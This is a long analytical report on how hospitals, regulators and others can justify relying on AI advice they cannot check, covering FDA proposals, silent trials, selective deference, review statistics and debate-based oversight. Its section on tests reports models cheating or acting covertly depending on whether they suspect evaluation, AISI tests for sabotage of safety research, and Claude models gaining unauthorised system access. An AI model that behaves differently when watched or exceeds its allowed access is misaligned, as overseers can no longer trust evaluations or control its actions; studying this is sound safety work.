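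Legal advice to doctors is hard to follow when they can't check a tool. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to "always check the results of an AI process" before making a decision, and tells organisations to make sure clinicians can interpret any recommendation. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram, but a doctor using FRAX has no way to check its fracture forecast, even though she is still responsible for doing so.

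Unclear liability may also keep useful tools out of hospitals. The UK's National AI Commission agreed that it was a significant obstacle to adoption. Troutman Pepper (2024), a US law firm, describes a request for Congress to protect healthcare providers from malpractice claims involving AI. Such protection would remove one reason for providers to reject good advice from AI, but it would also give them less reason to scrutinize bad advice.

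NHS Resolution recommends that hospitals record which version of a tool they were using and why clinicians followed or overrode it. These records would fill much of the gap in incident reporting, since an investigator could see what the software had advised. They would also make it legally riskier for a doctor to disagree with the software. If 12 of every 100 sepsis alerts are correct, as at Michigan, a doctor who dismisses an alert after examining the patient will usually be right. But nobody sues over the 88 false alarms, and a lawyer for one of the other 12 patients will have a record showing that the doctor dismissed a correct warning. Doctors may well respond by ordering antibiotics for patients they believe are healthy.

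## Proposed standards for granting and withdrawing reliance

Doctors would have less reason to practise defensively if standards set out in advance how far they should rely on a tool and when they should stop. The FDA is considering whether to examine generative software somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. Some hospitals increase their reliance on a tool in stages. Researchers have built systems that hand uncertain cases to a clinician, and some lawmakers require a person to review every decision.

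### How the FDA might judge risk

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a request for comment, not draft guidance. It proposes no change in policy and doesn't settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. The FDA has usually judged software by testing it on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's worry that generative software has too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical.

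Under the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, risk would depend on what the software does and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Software might give information, tell a person what to do, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital carries a lot of risk, even though the software only gives advice. When software acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

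Risk may also be higher when the user is a patient or a generalist, who is less likely to spot a mistake. The law firm WSGR notes that even a measurement that comes with no instruction to act could carry significant risk if users can't tell whether it is correct. This concern is closer to the problem of unverifiable advice than the time limits in the FDA's January guidance on decision support are.

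The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and hospitals among others, supports judging risk this way but says the paper gives no consistent basis for placing a product on either scale. It fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could bring much heavier requirements, which would lead companies to design products to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risk. It also objects to treating software for patients as riskier by default.

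Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA says evidence should increase with risk, but not how much evidence any level of risk would require. This seems a more serious gap. Until the FDA fills it, two companies could agree on how risky a product is and still disagree about whether it needs a trial.

### Examining software like a doctor

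The FDA's competency assessment would start with benchmarks, which are reusable tests that need no patients. Innolitics lists ten things these benchmarks might measure, including whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its intended use, asks the right follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Makers would have to test the finished product, because its instructions, data sources and screen design can change how the underlying model performs.

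Clinical confirmation would follow, in one or more of these forms:

- The maker runs the software on stored inputs from real patients.
- A clinic runs it on live patients and hides the output from staff, which the FDA calls "shadow deployment" and others call a silent trial.
- Trained actors play patients and talk to it.
- Clinicians judge its answers on real cases.
- Researchers run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

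The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds these methods reasonable and familiar, but points out that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should decide what counts as passing. The paper also doesn't specify sample sizes.

A medical licensing exam can't cover every case a doctor might meet, but it is still informative, partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain the treatment of heart failure can almost certainly read a drug chart. Software may be able to explain the treatment but not read the chart, so a good exam score is weaker evidence of what it can do outside the exam. The Chamber makes a related objection when it asks the FDA to assess performance on defined tasks instead of "generalized 'competency'". Makers could also have trained their models on published test questions, which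 would inflate the models' scores.

A benchmark of the software alone may also be a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 did much better alone than the physicians who could use it. WSGR reports that the FDA recognises this problem and may in some cases assess the clinician and the software together. Joint assessment would be a big improvement if makers had to include cases where the software is wrong.

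The FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care. A tool that is worse than a specialist could still help patients who can't see one. But that comparison wouldn't justify using the tool in a hospital that has specialists.

### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for drift.

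Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests only one version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells help with FDA submissions, but its argument has some merit. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

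That reluctance seems justified for tools whose mistakes are slow to appear. Even a ten-point fall in a sepsis alert's sensitivity can take a hospital more than a year to detect, and patients would come to harm in the meantime. Products are also hard to remove once hospitals depend on them, as the long use of Epic's first sepsis model shows. The trade makes more sense where hospitals can find mistakes within days and the mistakes do little damage.

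The FDA is already trying something like it in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect data from real patients without first getting authorisation. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone using an AI voice.

People disagree about who should do the monitoring. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold tech companies responsible, which they say are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Hospitals took the same position in earlier comments on monitoring, summarised by MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association said that the opacity of many systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to find, and that some rural hospitals have no staff to look for them. The manufacturers' group AdvaMed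 opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements.

Another industry group argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. The British mammography program's recall rate jumped after an equipment upgrade, which is good evidence against this.

Neither an algorithm's maker nor the hospital using it can assess it alone. A workable rule would require the maker to supply version histories and test results and the hospital to supply outcome data, with someone paying small hospitals for that work.

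Patient advocates want monitoring to cover more than accuracy. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the FDA that device errors cause patients extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed. Hospitals seldom count these effects. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient wants more oversight of general chatbots, even those that companies don't market for health. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that the August paper never mentions neurodivergent users.

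The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices took several years to lead to its main guidance. Until then, hospitals will have to set most of the rules themselves.

### Extending trust in stages

A hospital can increase its reliance on a tool in stages. It can test the tool on its own stored records, run it on new patients without showing clinicians the output, show them the output while they still make every decision, and only then let the tool handle a narrow task by itself. The tool must perform well enough at each stage to move to the next, and the hospital names a person who can return it to an earlier stage or switch it off.

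Part of this is becoming a professional standard. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter for Imaging*, 2026). Under the parameter, radiology departments should keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them locally before deployment, and monitor them for drift afterwards (Awesome Capital, *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters*, 2026).

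A silent trial, in which a model runs on new patients while its predictions are hidden from clinicians, can catch failures that testing during development misses. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model that uses ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which of them have an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development, but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran it in a silent trial.

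The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial patients. If the hospital had gone straight from development to use, surgeons would have seen worthless predictions from a model with an excellent record. No child was affected, because nobody saw the predictions.

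Another Toronto hospital, St Michael's, has gone a stage further. It ran CHARTWatch, a system that predicts when a patient is about to deteriorate, in silent mode before showing its alerts to staff on the general medicine wards. Amol Verma and colleagues (2024) compared the period after the launch with earlier years. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, while on comparable wards without the system they fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the pandemic occurred in the middle of it, so the system may account for only part of the improvement. But a hospital should want this kind of evidence before it gives a tool more influence.

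Staging has limits. A silent trial measures accuracy but can't show how staff will respond to the output, so the first months of supervised use are also an experiment. Silent trials also work only when outcomes are known fairly soon. A silent trial of FRAX would take ten years, so a hospital that wants to use it has to rely on old records or on studies done elsewhere. Few small hospitals could do what the Toronto teams did.

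The rules for withdrawing a tool need as much thought as the rules for adopting it. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained. A hospital could write down other triggers for a pause in advance, such as a doubling of the alert rate in a week, a change to the scanners, or a missed case that any clinician would have caught. The person responsible for pausing the tool should be able to act on a trigger without first proving that the tool is at fault. Staff also need to know how to work without the tool, or switching it off could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

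American law does not fit this approach well when hospitals build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should oversee these models but not regulate them as commercial devices.

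### Software that hands over uncertain cases

A hospital can also rely on a tool for some patients and not others. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a method for this in 2023, called CoDoC. It is a second, simple program that decides whether to accept an AI's answer or ask a clinician. It works like this:

- The hospital collects past cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the truth.
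- CoDoC compares how often the AI and the clinician were right at each level of the score.
- Where the AI did better, its answer stands in future. Where the clinician did better, the case goes to a clinician.

CoDoC never looks at the scan or inside the AI, so a hospital could use it with a secret commercial product, provided that the product gives a score. Here is an invented example with 10,000 past cases:

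| AI score | Cases | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| Middle | 3,000 | 75% | 88% | Clinician |
| High | 1,000 | 93% | 90% | AI |

Together, the AI and the clinician would be right in 95.1% of cases, compared with 91.2% for the AI alone and 93.6% for the clinician alone. The clinician would see only 3,000 of the 10,000 cases. A real system would also weigh missed disease more heavily than false alarms.

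CoDoC's results are good, but they all come from stored data. On British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

In another simulation, Sarah Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on stored Dutch mammograms. Their AI estimated its own uncertainty and decided only the cases where that uncertainty was low. Radiologists could have skipped about 38% of the mammograms, with about as many cancers found and about as many women recalled.

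Such simulations assume that clinicians will be as accurate on the cases they receive as they were before, which may not be true. In an experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022), people identified animals in wildlife photographs that an AI had passed to them. They did best when they knew the AI had done this but couldn't see its guess. A later system for language models, by Joshua Strong and colleagues, sends the clinician guidance with each case it hands over. The guidance could help, but it could also steer the clinician towards a mistake on the cases where the model is weakest.

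The main weakness of selective deference is that a model can be confidently wrong. CoDoC partly addresses this. If the AI's high scores had often been wrong in the past, the clinician would have done better on those cases, so CoDoC would send similar ones to the clinician. But it can't handle errors that are new or that are rare among past cases with the same score.

Suppose 20 of the 6,000 patients with low scores have an unusual tumour that the AI always mistakes for healthy tissue. They are only 0.3% of the group, so the AI can still be right 99% of the time and keep the whole group, which means no clinician sees them. Sending clinicians more cases near the boundary wouldn't help, because these patients aren't near it. A new scanner that lowered every score would make things worse, because patients who used to go to a clinician would now stay with the AI.

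A hospital therefore needs the same random checks as for chest X-rays that software clears alone. The checks must include the cases where the AI reports the highest confidence, because that confidence can't be the only test of when it is justified. A language model may not provide a reliable confidence score, only a fluent answer that sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

### Requiring a person to review every answer

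Mandatory review looks like the safest standard, and lawmakers favor it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician, rather than an algorithm alone, to make any decision that care for an insurer's member is not medically necessary.

But a reviewer can approve a decision without reviewing it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that compared diagnoses with treatments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to study a patient's case, whether or not the refusals were justified. Cigna said the program sped up payment for routine care.

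A rule that requires review should also require evidence that the reviewer catches the tool's mistakes. The hospital should measure what share of the tool's wrong answers she corrects and how often she overrules correct ones. In Chen's eye-tracking study, the median reader caught 39% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark. At that rate, if a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers, review would reduce the number missed to about 6.

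The next step is to decide how many cases are enough. Suppose a tool and its reviewer together get through *n* cases without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the same limit that applies to rare harms in trials. A clean run of 300 cases therefore supports a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 supports one below 0.1%. Any failure raises the number needed:

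| Failures found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases needed to support 1% | Cases needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 780 | 7,800 |

The hospital must set the number of cases beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the results look good, the bound no longer holds. The cases must also resemble the ones to come. Someone must have compared each answer with the truth, so three hundred cases in which nobody complained don't count.

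These numbers grow quickly when the disease is rare. To show that fewer than 1% of ill patients go undetected, a hospital needs 300 ill patients. If the disease affects 1 person in 100, finding them means testing about 30,000 people. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would mean testing about 300,000. Even MASAI's AI group contained only 420 known cancers, and screening missed 82 of them. No screening tool will catch every case, so the 3/*n* rule is more useful for narrower failures that should almost never happen, such as clearing an X-ray that shows a large, obvious tumour.

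As the tool becomes more accurate, it also becomes harder to know whether the person reviewing its answers is still paying attention, because her ability to catch mistakes can be tested only when the tool makes them. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 5,000 cases, rising to about 50,000 for a better version that is wrong in 0.2%.

A hospital can measure how often a reviewer catches the tool's errors more quickly by adding old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice to her list. These cases must never involve patients whose care depends on the result. If she catches 45 of 50 errors, her true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may resent the test, but it is much better than assuming that a reviewer checked the advice because she signed off on it. If reviewers catch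 almost none of the errors, the hospital should treat the tool as acting alone and ask for the evidence required of a tool used that way.

### Why an update reopens the question

All this evidence applies directly only to the version that produced it. A clean run of 3,000 cases is not direct evidence about a program that the maker has since retrained, because retraining can improve average performance and still introduce a new mistake.

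Frequent updates can make it impossible to collect enough evidence about any one version. If a maker updates a sepsis alert every three months and the hospital has five sepsis cases a month, there will be only 15 cases on which to judge each version. Even if a version caught all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Makers of generative products may not control when their products change, because many depend on a general model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants advice on how device makers should detect such changes. Innolitics suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. A maker could also insist on a contract that keeps the model at one version until the maker has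 tested the next. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which model companies could describe their models and promise notice of updates, though it admits they have limited incentive to disclose.

Like MASAI's researchers, hospitals can keep a set of old cases with known answers and run each new version on it, so they don't have to start from nothing each time. Cases where the old and new versions disagree can quickly reveal a new fault, but stored cases gradually stop resembling current patients. The set also has to stay secret, or makers may tune their products to it. Two correct answers from a language model may be worded very differently, so people have to grade the answers again for each new version. The FDA is open to having another AI grade them if it is independent, but someone then has to test that AI.

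A sensible rule would move an updated tool back a stage. The old version would stay in use while the new one runs silently alongside it, and the hospital would switch once the new one has done at least as well on enough cases. This delay can harm patients if the update fixes a dangerous fault, so an urgent repair might justify switching at once, with clinicians checking the new version more closely until it has been tested on enough cases.

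### Evidence for each degree of reliance

The FDA hasn't specified what evidence each level of risk requires, so the requirements in the table that are based on its paper are an interpretation of the methods the paper lists.

| Degree of reliance | Main proposal | Evidence needed first | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the output | Staged reliance | Acceptable accuracy on the hospital's stored records | Results on new patients are much worse than on old ones |
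| A clinician weighs the output with other information | FDA paper; staged reliance | Benchmarks of the finished product, then a silent trial on local patients that covers calibration and important subgroups | Accuracy falls, or the alert rate or equipment changes sharply |
| A clinician usually follows the output but must review it | Mandatory review | The share of the tool's real mistakes that reviewers catch, and the share of its correct answers that they overrule | Reviewers miss planted mistakes or spend too little time to have looked |
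| The tool decides cases it is sure about and hands over the rest | Selective deference | The error rate among the cases it keeps, with enough ill patients to bound the misses, and clinicians' accuracy on the cases they receive | Random checks find confident mistakes, or scores shift after a change |
| The tool acts alone on a narrow task | FDA paper; limited autonomy | A prospective study against a strong reference standard, a trial of patient outcomes where mistakes could do serious harm, and about 3,000 clean cases for each failure that must stay below 0.1% | Any serious failure, or any update that has not yet run silently beside the old version |

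## How far the clinical record applies to AI advice outside medicine

The clinical record can teach decision-makers outside medicine a good deal about how people treat advice they can't check, but it is less help in finding out whether the advice was right. A hospital that waits long enough can collect 3,000 clean cases for testing an algorithm that reads medical images, while a city council that asks a language model whether to build a tram line has only one case. If the council builds the line, it will eventually learn how many people ride the trams, but never how the city would have done if it had bought more buses instead.

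### What carries over

In Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays, wrong advice misled doctors whether they thought it came from software or from a radiologist. Officials and managers can probably be misled in the same way. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Afterwards, the participants were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. An official who checks a model's advice may therefore become more confident in it even when it is wrong.

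The same paper summarises Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment would have done with a 90% accurate tool. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the pattern may not hold for newer systems. Still, a government that relies on an official to catch a model's mistakes before signing off should measure how many she catches, as a hospital should.

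Outside medicine, too, accuracy depends on the setting, probably more for a general model than for a sepsis score. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes two hypothetical clinics that use the same language model. In one, the model immediately answers a question about a drug interaction. In the other, the surrounding software makes it first ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. The clinics get different advice from the same model, so testing the model alone can't show which clinic's patients are safer. Two councils could differ in the same way if only one gave the model its traffic counts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses Epic's sepsis score to make the broader point that a tool can do well in its developer's tests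 and badly in real use.

### Tasks that repeat and answers that arrive

Some advice outside medicine is much like clinical advice. A bank that predicts which borrowers will default makes the same kind of forecast thousands of times and finds out within a few years who repaid. Like a clinic that doesn't find out about missed cases, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Local validation and silent trials should work about as well for the bank as for a hospital.

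They work badly for the tram line, and waiting for the result doesn't help much. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations turn out well 70% of the time and a poor one's 50% of the time, since luck and competent builders also matter. If the council initially thought its adviser was equally likely to be good or poor, one success would raise the probability that it is good to only 58%. Telling the two advisers apart would take about 35 decisions, according to the formula used earlier for detecting a fall in sensitivity. A council that makes one such decision every two years would need 70 years. It could use other cities' results, but someone would have to decide which cities are similar enough to count, which is the reference-class problem.

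The model may also be worse at this kind of task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid and expect AI to keep improving quickly. But when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

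Evaluations by METR, which tests what AI models can do, are consistent with this. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

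A few open-ended tasks are weak evidence for the size of the gap, and a newer model could narrow it. But the gap is hard to measure, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to defer. A council may know that a model writes excellent software and solves hard mathematical problems. The model's advice on trams will be just as fluent, and nothing in it will show that the model's record comes from a different kind of task.

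People have always taken strategic advice from consultants and economists who, like the model, had no measured record. A sensible council weighs the arguments in a consultant's report, and it would be odd to ask less of a model. The council should also be careful about counting agreement among consultants as confirmation, because three who all used the same model have given it roughly one opinion.

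### A tool that may recognise a test

A sepsis score produces the same number from the same inputs whether or not researchers are watching. In the mammography experiments, the readers behaved differently under test. With a general language model, the tool itself may also behave differently. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that using test results to predict behaviour in real use assumes the model follows much the same policy in both. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke a similar assumption by detecting official emissions tests and making the engine run cleaner during them.

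The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release, including with alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model reliably follows the goals people intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute puts a model in simulated scenarios as a research assistant at an AI company and looks for attempts to sabotage safety research.

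AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) summarises recent test findings. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and there is no figure from real use to compare with the 96%. Models may also suspect a test when nobody is testing them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were talking to real users still put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%. If Mythos 5.2 wonders about tests almost as often in real use as in the laboratory, the fact that it wonders is weak evidence of which setting it is in.

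But models can often tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and tasks as one or the other. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These results don't show how often models make this distinction unprompted, or what they do as a result.

A model's output is also a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found that it could be used to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that it had recognised a test, and the internal signal barely correlated with what the model wrote about being tested. A figure far below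 96% would therefore not have been very reassuring.

Most importantly, a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The figures for the previous version were 57% and 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task.

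Suspicion that nothing real is at stake can also make a model's behaviour worse, because the model may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

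The arithmetic shows why the direction matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and in 50% of real uses. These failure rates are invented:

| | Fails when it suspects a test | Fails when it does not | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion improves behaviour | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Suspicion makes no difference | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
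| Suspicion worsens behaviour | 10% | 1% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

In the first row, the model fails four times as often in use as it does in tests. To find out which row applies, testers need runs in which the model does not suspect it is being tested. At 96% suspicion, only 40 of every 1,000 runs would qualify. If the model behaved well in all 40, its true failure rate when it does not suspect a test could still be as high as about 7%, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule.

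So the 96% weakens the evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves well when nobody is testing it, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves badly. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by another pseudonymous writer, cheema (2026), Anthropic's report on the model leaves the same question open. The company's analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, but the report has little on whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

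Testers also can't easily tell whether a model behaves differently in tests for an innocent reason or a worrying one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that reacts to some quirk of test prompts from one that behaves well in tests so that it can pursue other aims elsewhere. The two look the same during the test. The best remedy is probably to grade a random sample of the model's real work, which has no signs of a test for the model to detect. But somebody has to be able to grade that work, and this was the difficulty with the tram line.

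### Proofs that a separate program checks

People can rely on a mathematical proof they can't follow, even if its author has no track record, when a computer can check every step. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that makes this kind of checking possible.

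A proof in Lean spells out every definition and step in a formal language. A fairly small program, called the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. This check is mechanical even when finding the proof takes great ingenuity.

If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. The proof would be just as valid if it came from an AI that had produced 999 faulty ones before it, or that suspected it was being tested. But a nurse who can't check a sepsis alert can judge it only by how earlier alerts turned out.

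People still have to trust the proof checker's kernel, which could contain a bug. But anyone can read its code, and other programmers can write a second checker to check the same proof. The kernel also does one narrow task repeatedly, so it has the kind of track record that a clinical tool can have but a strategic adviser can't.

The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone must still judge whether that statement matches what people meant. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A student can compare that sentence with the formal version. If the author had mistakenly written the theorem only for *n* = 4, the kernel would accept a valid proof, but only of a case Fermat settled himself. Some mistakes are harder to see. For example, subtracting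 5 from 3 with Lean's basic counting numbers gives 0, so a familiar-looking formula may mean something its reader didn't intend.

Judging whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning depends more on experts as the definitions get longer. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started, and a good mathematician who knows Lean could compare the two versions. A theorem about quantum physics may rest on a long chain of definitions, and a non-specialist can't tell whether they match what physicists have in mind.

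The same method works for some software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification. The guarantee is strong, but it assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it doesn't show that the specification describes what users need.

Medicine could use such proofs in places. A proof could show, for example, that the imaginary chemotherapy program Durán and Jongsma discuss never recommends more than a stated maximum dose. It could not show that this maximum is safe for a frail patient, because that depends on facts about the patient's body that can't be derived from axioms. A checker could likewise confirm that the tram line's budget adds up, or that the case for building it follows from the forecasts, but the council would still be relying on the forecasts.

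### Judging answers beyond one's own ability

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In one well-known method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that people can recognise a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out, even if they wouldn't have found it themselves. If this works, debate could help with questions that come up only once, because the judge doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

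Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of the public, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In a comparison condition, participants could question a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement.

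| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These results give some grounds for optimism. A single confident adviser did not help people, as the experiments on automation bias would predict, but adding an opposing argument did. Several judges together did better still. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of disputed claims about Covid-19, found that human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Debate may also improve the models. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training with debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were graded.

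The same figures also give reasons for doubt. An accuracy of 57.6% is modest when guessing between two statements would be right half the time. The participants had started below half, so some of the improvement could have come from people dropping a mistaken belief and then guessing. The single-adviser group started about ten points higher and had less room to improve in this way. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test does not support this (*p* = 1.0). When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

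A single adviser who is as likely to argue for the false answer as the true one is also much worse than a real model, so beating it proves little. Recchia and colleagues set a harder test, using difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told 192 participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Accepting every answer would have given a score of 75%, and Recchia and colleagues reasonably want any oversight method to beat that.

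They also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy helps less as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a similar finding from a comparison of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success fell in every game as the system grew stronger.

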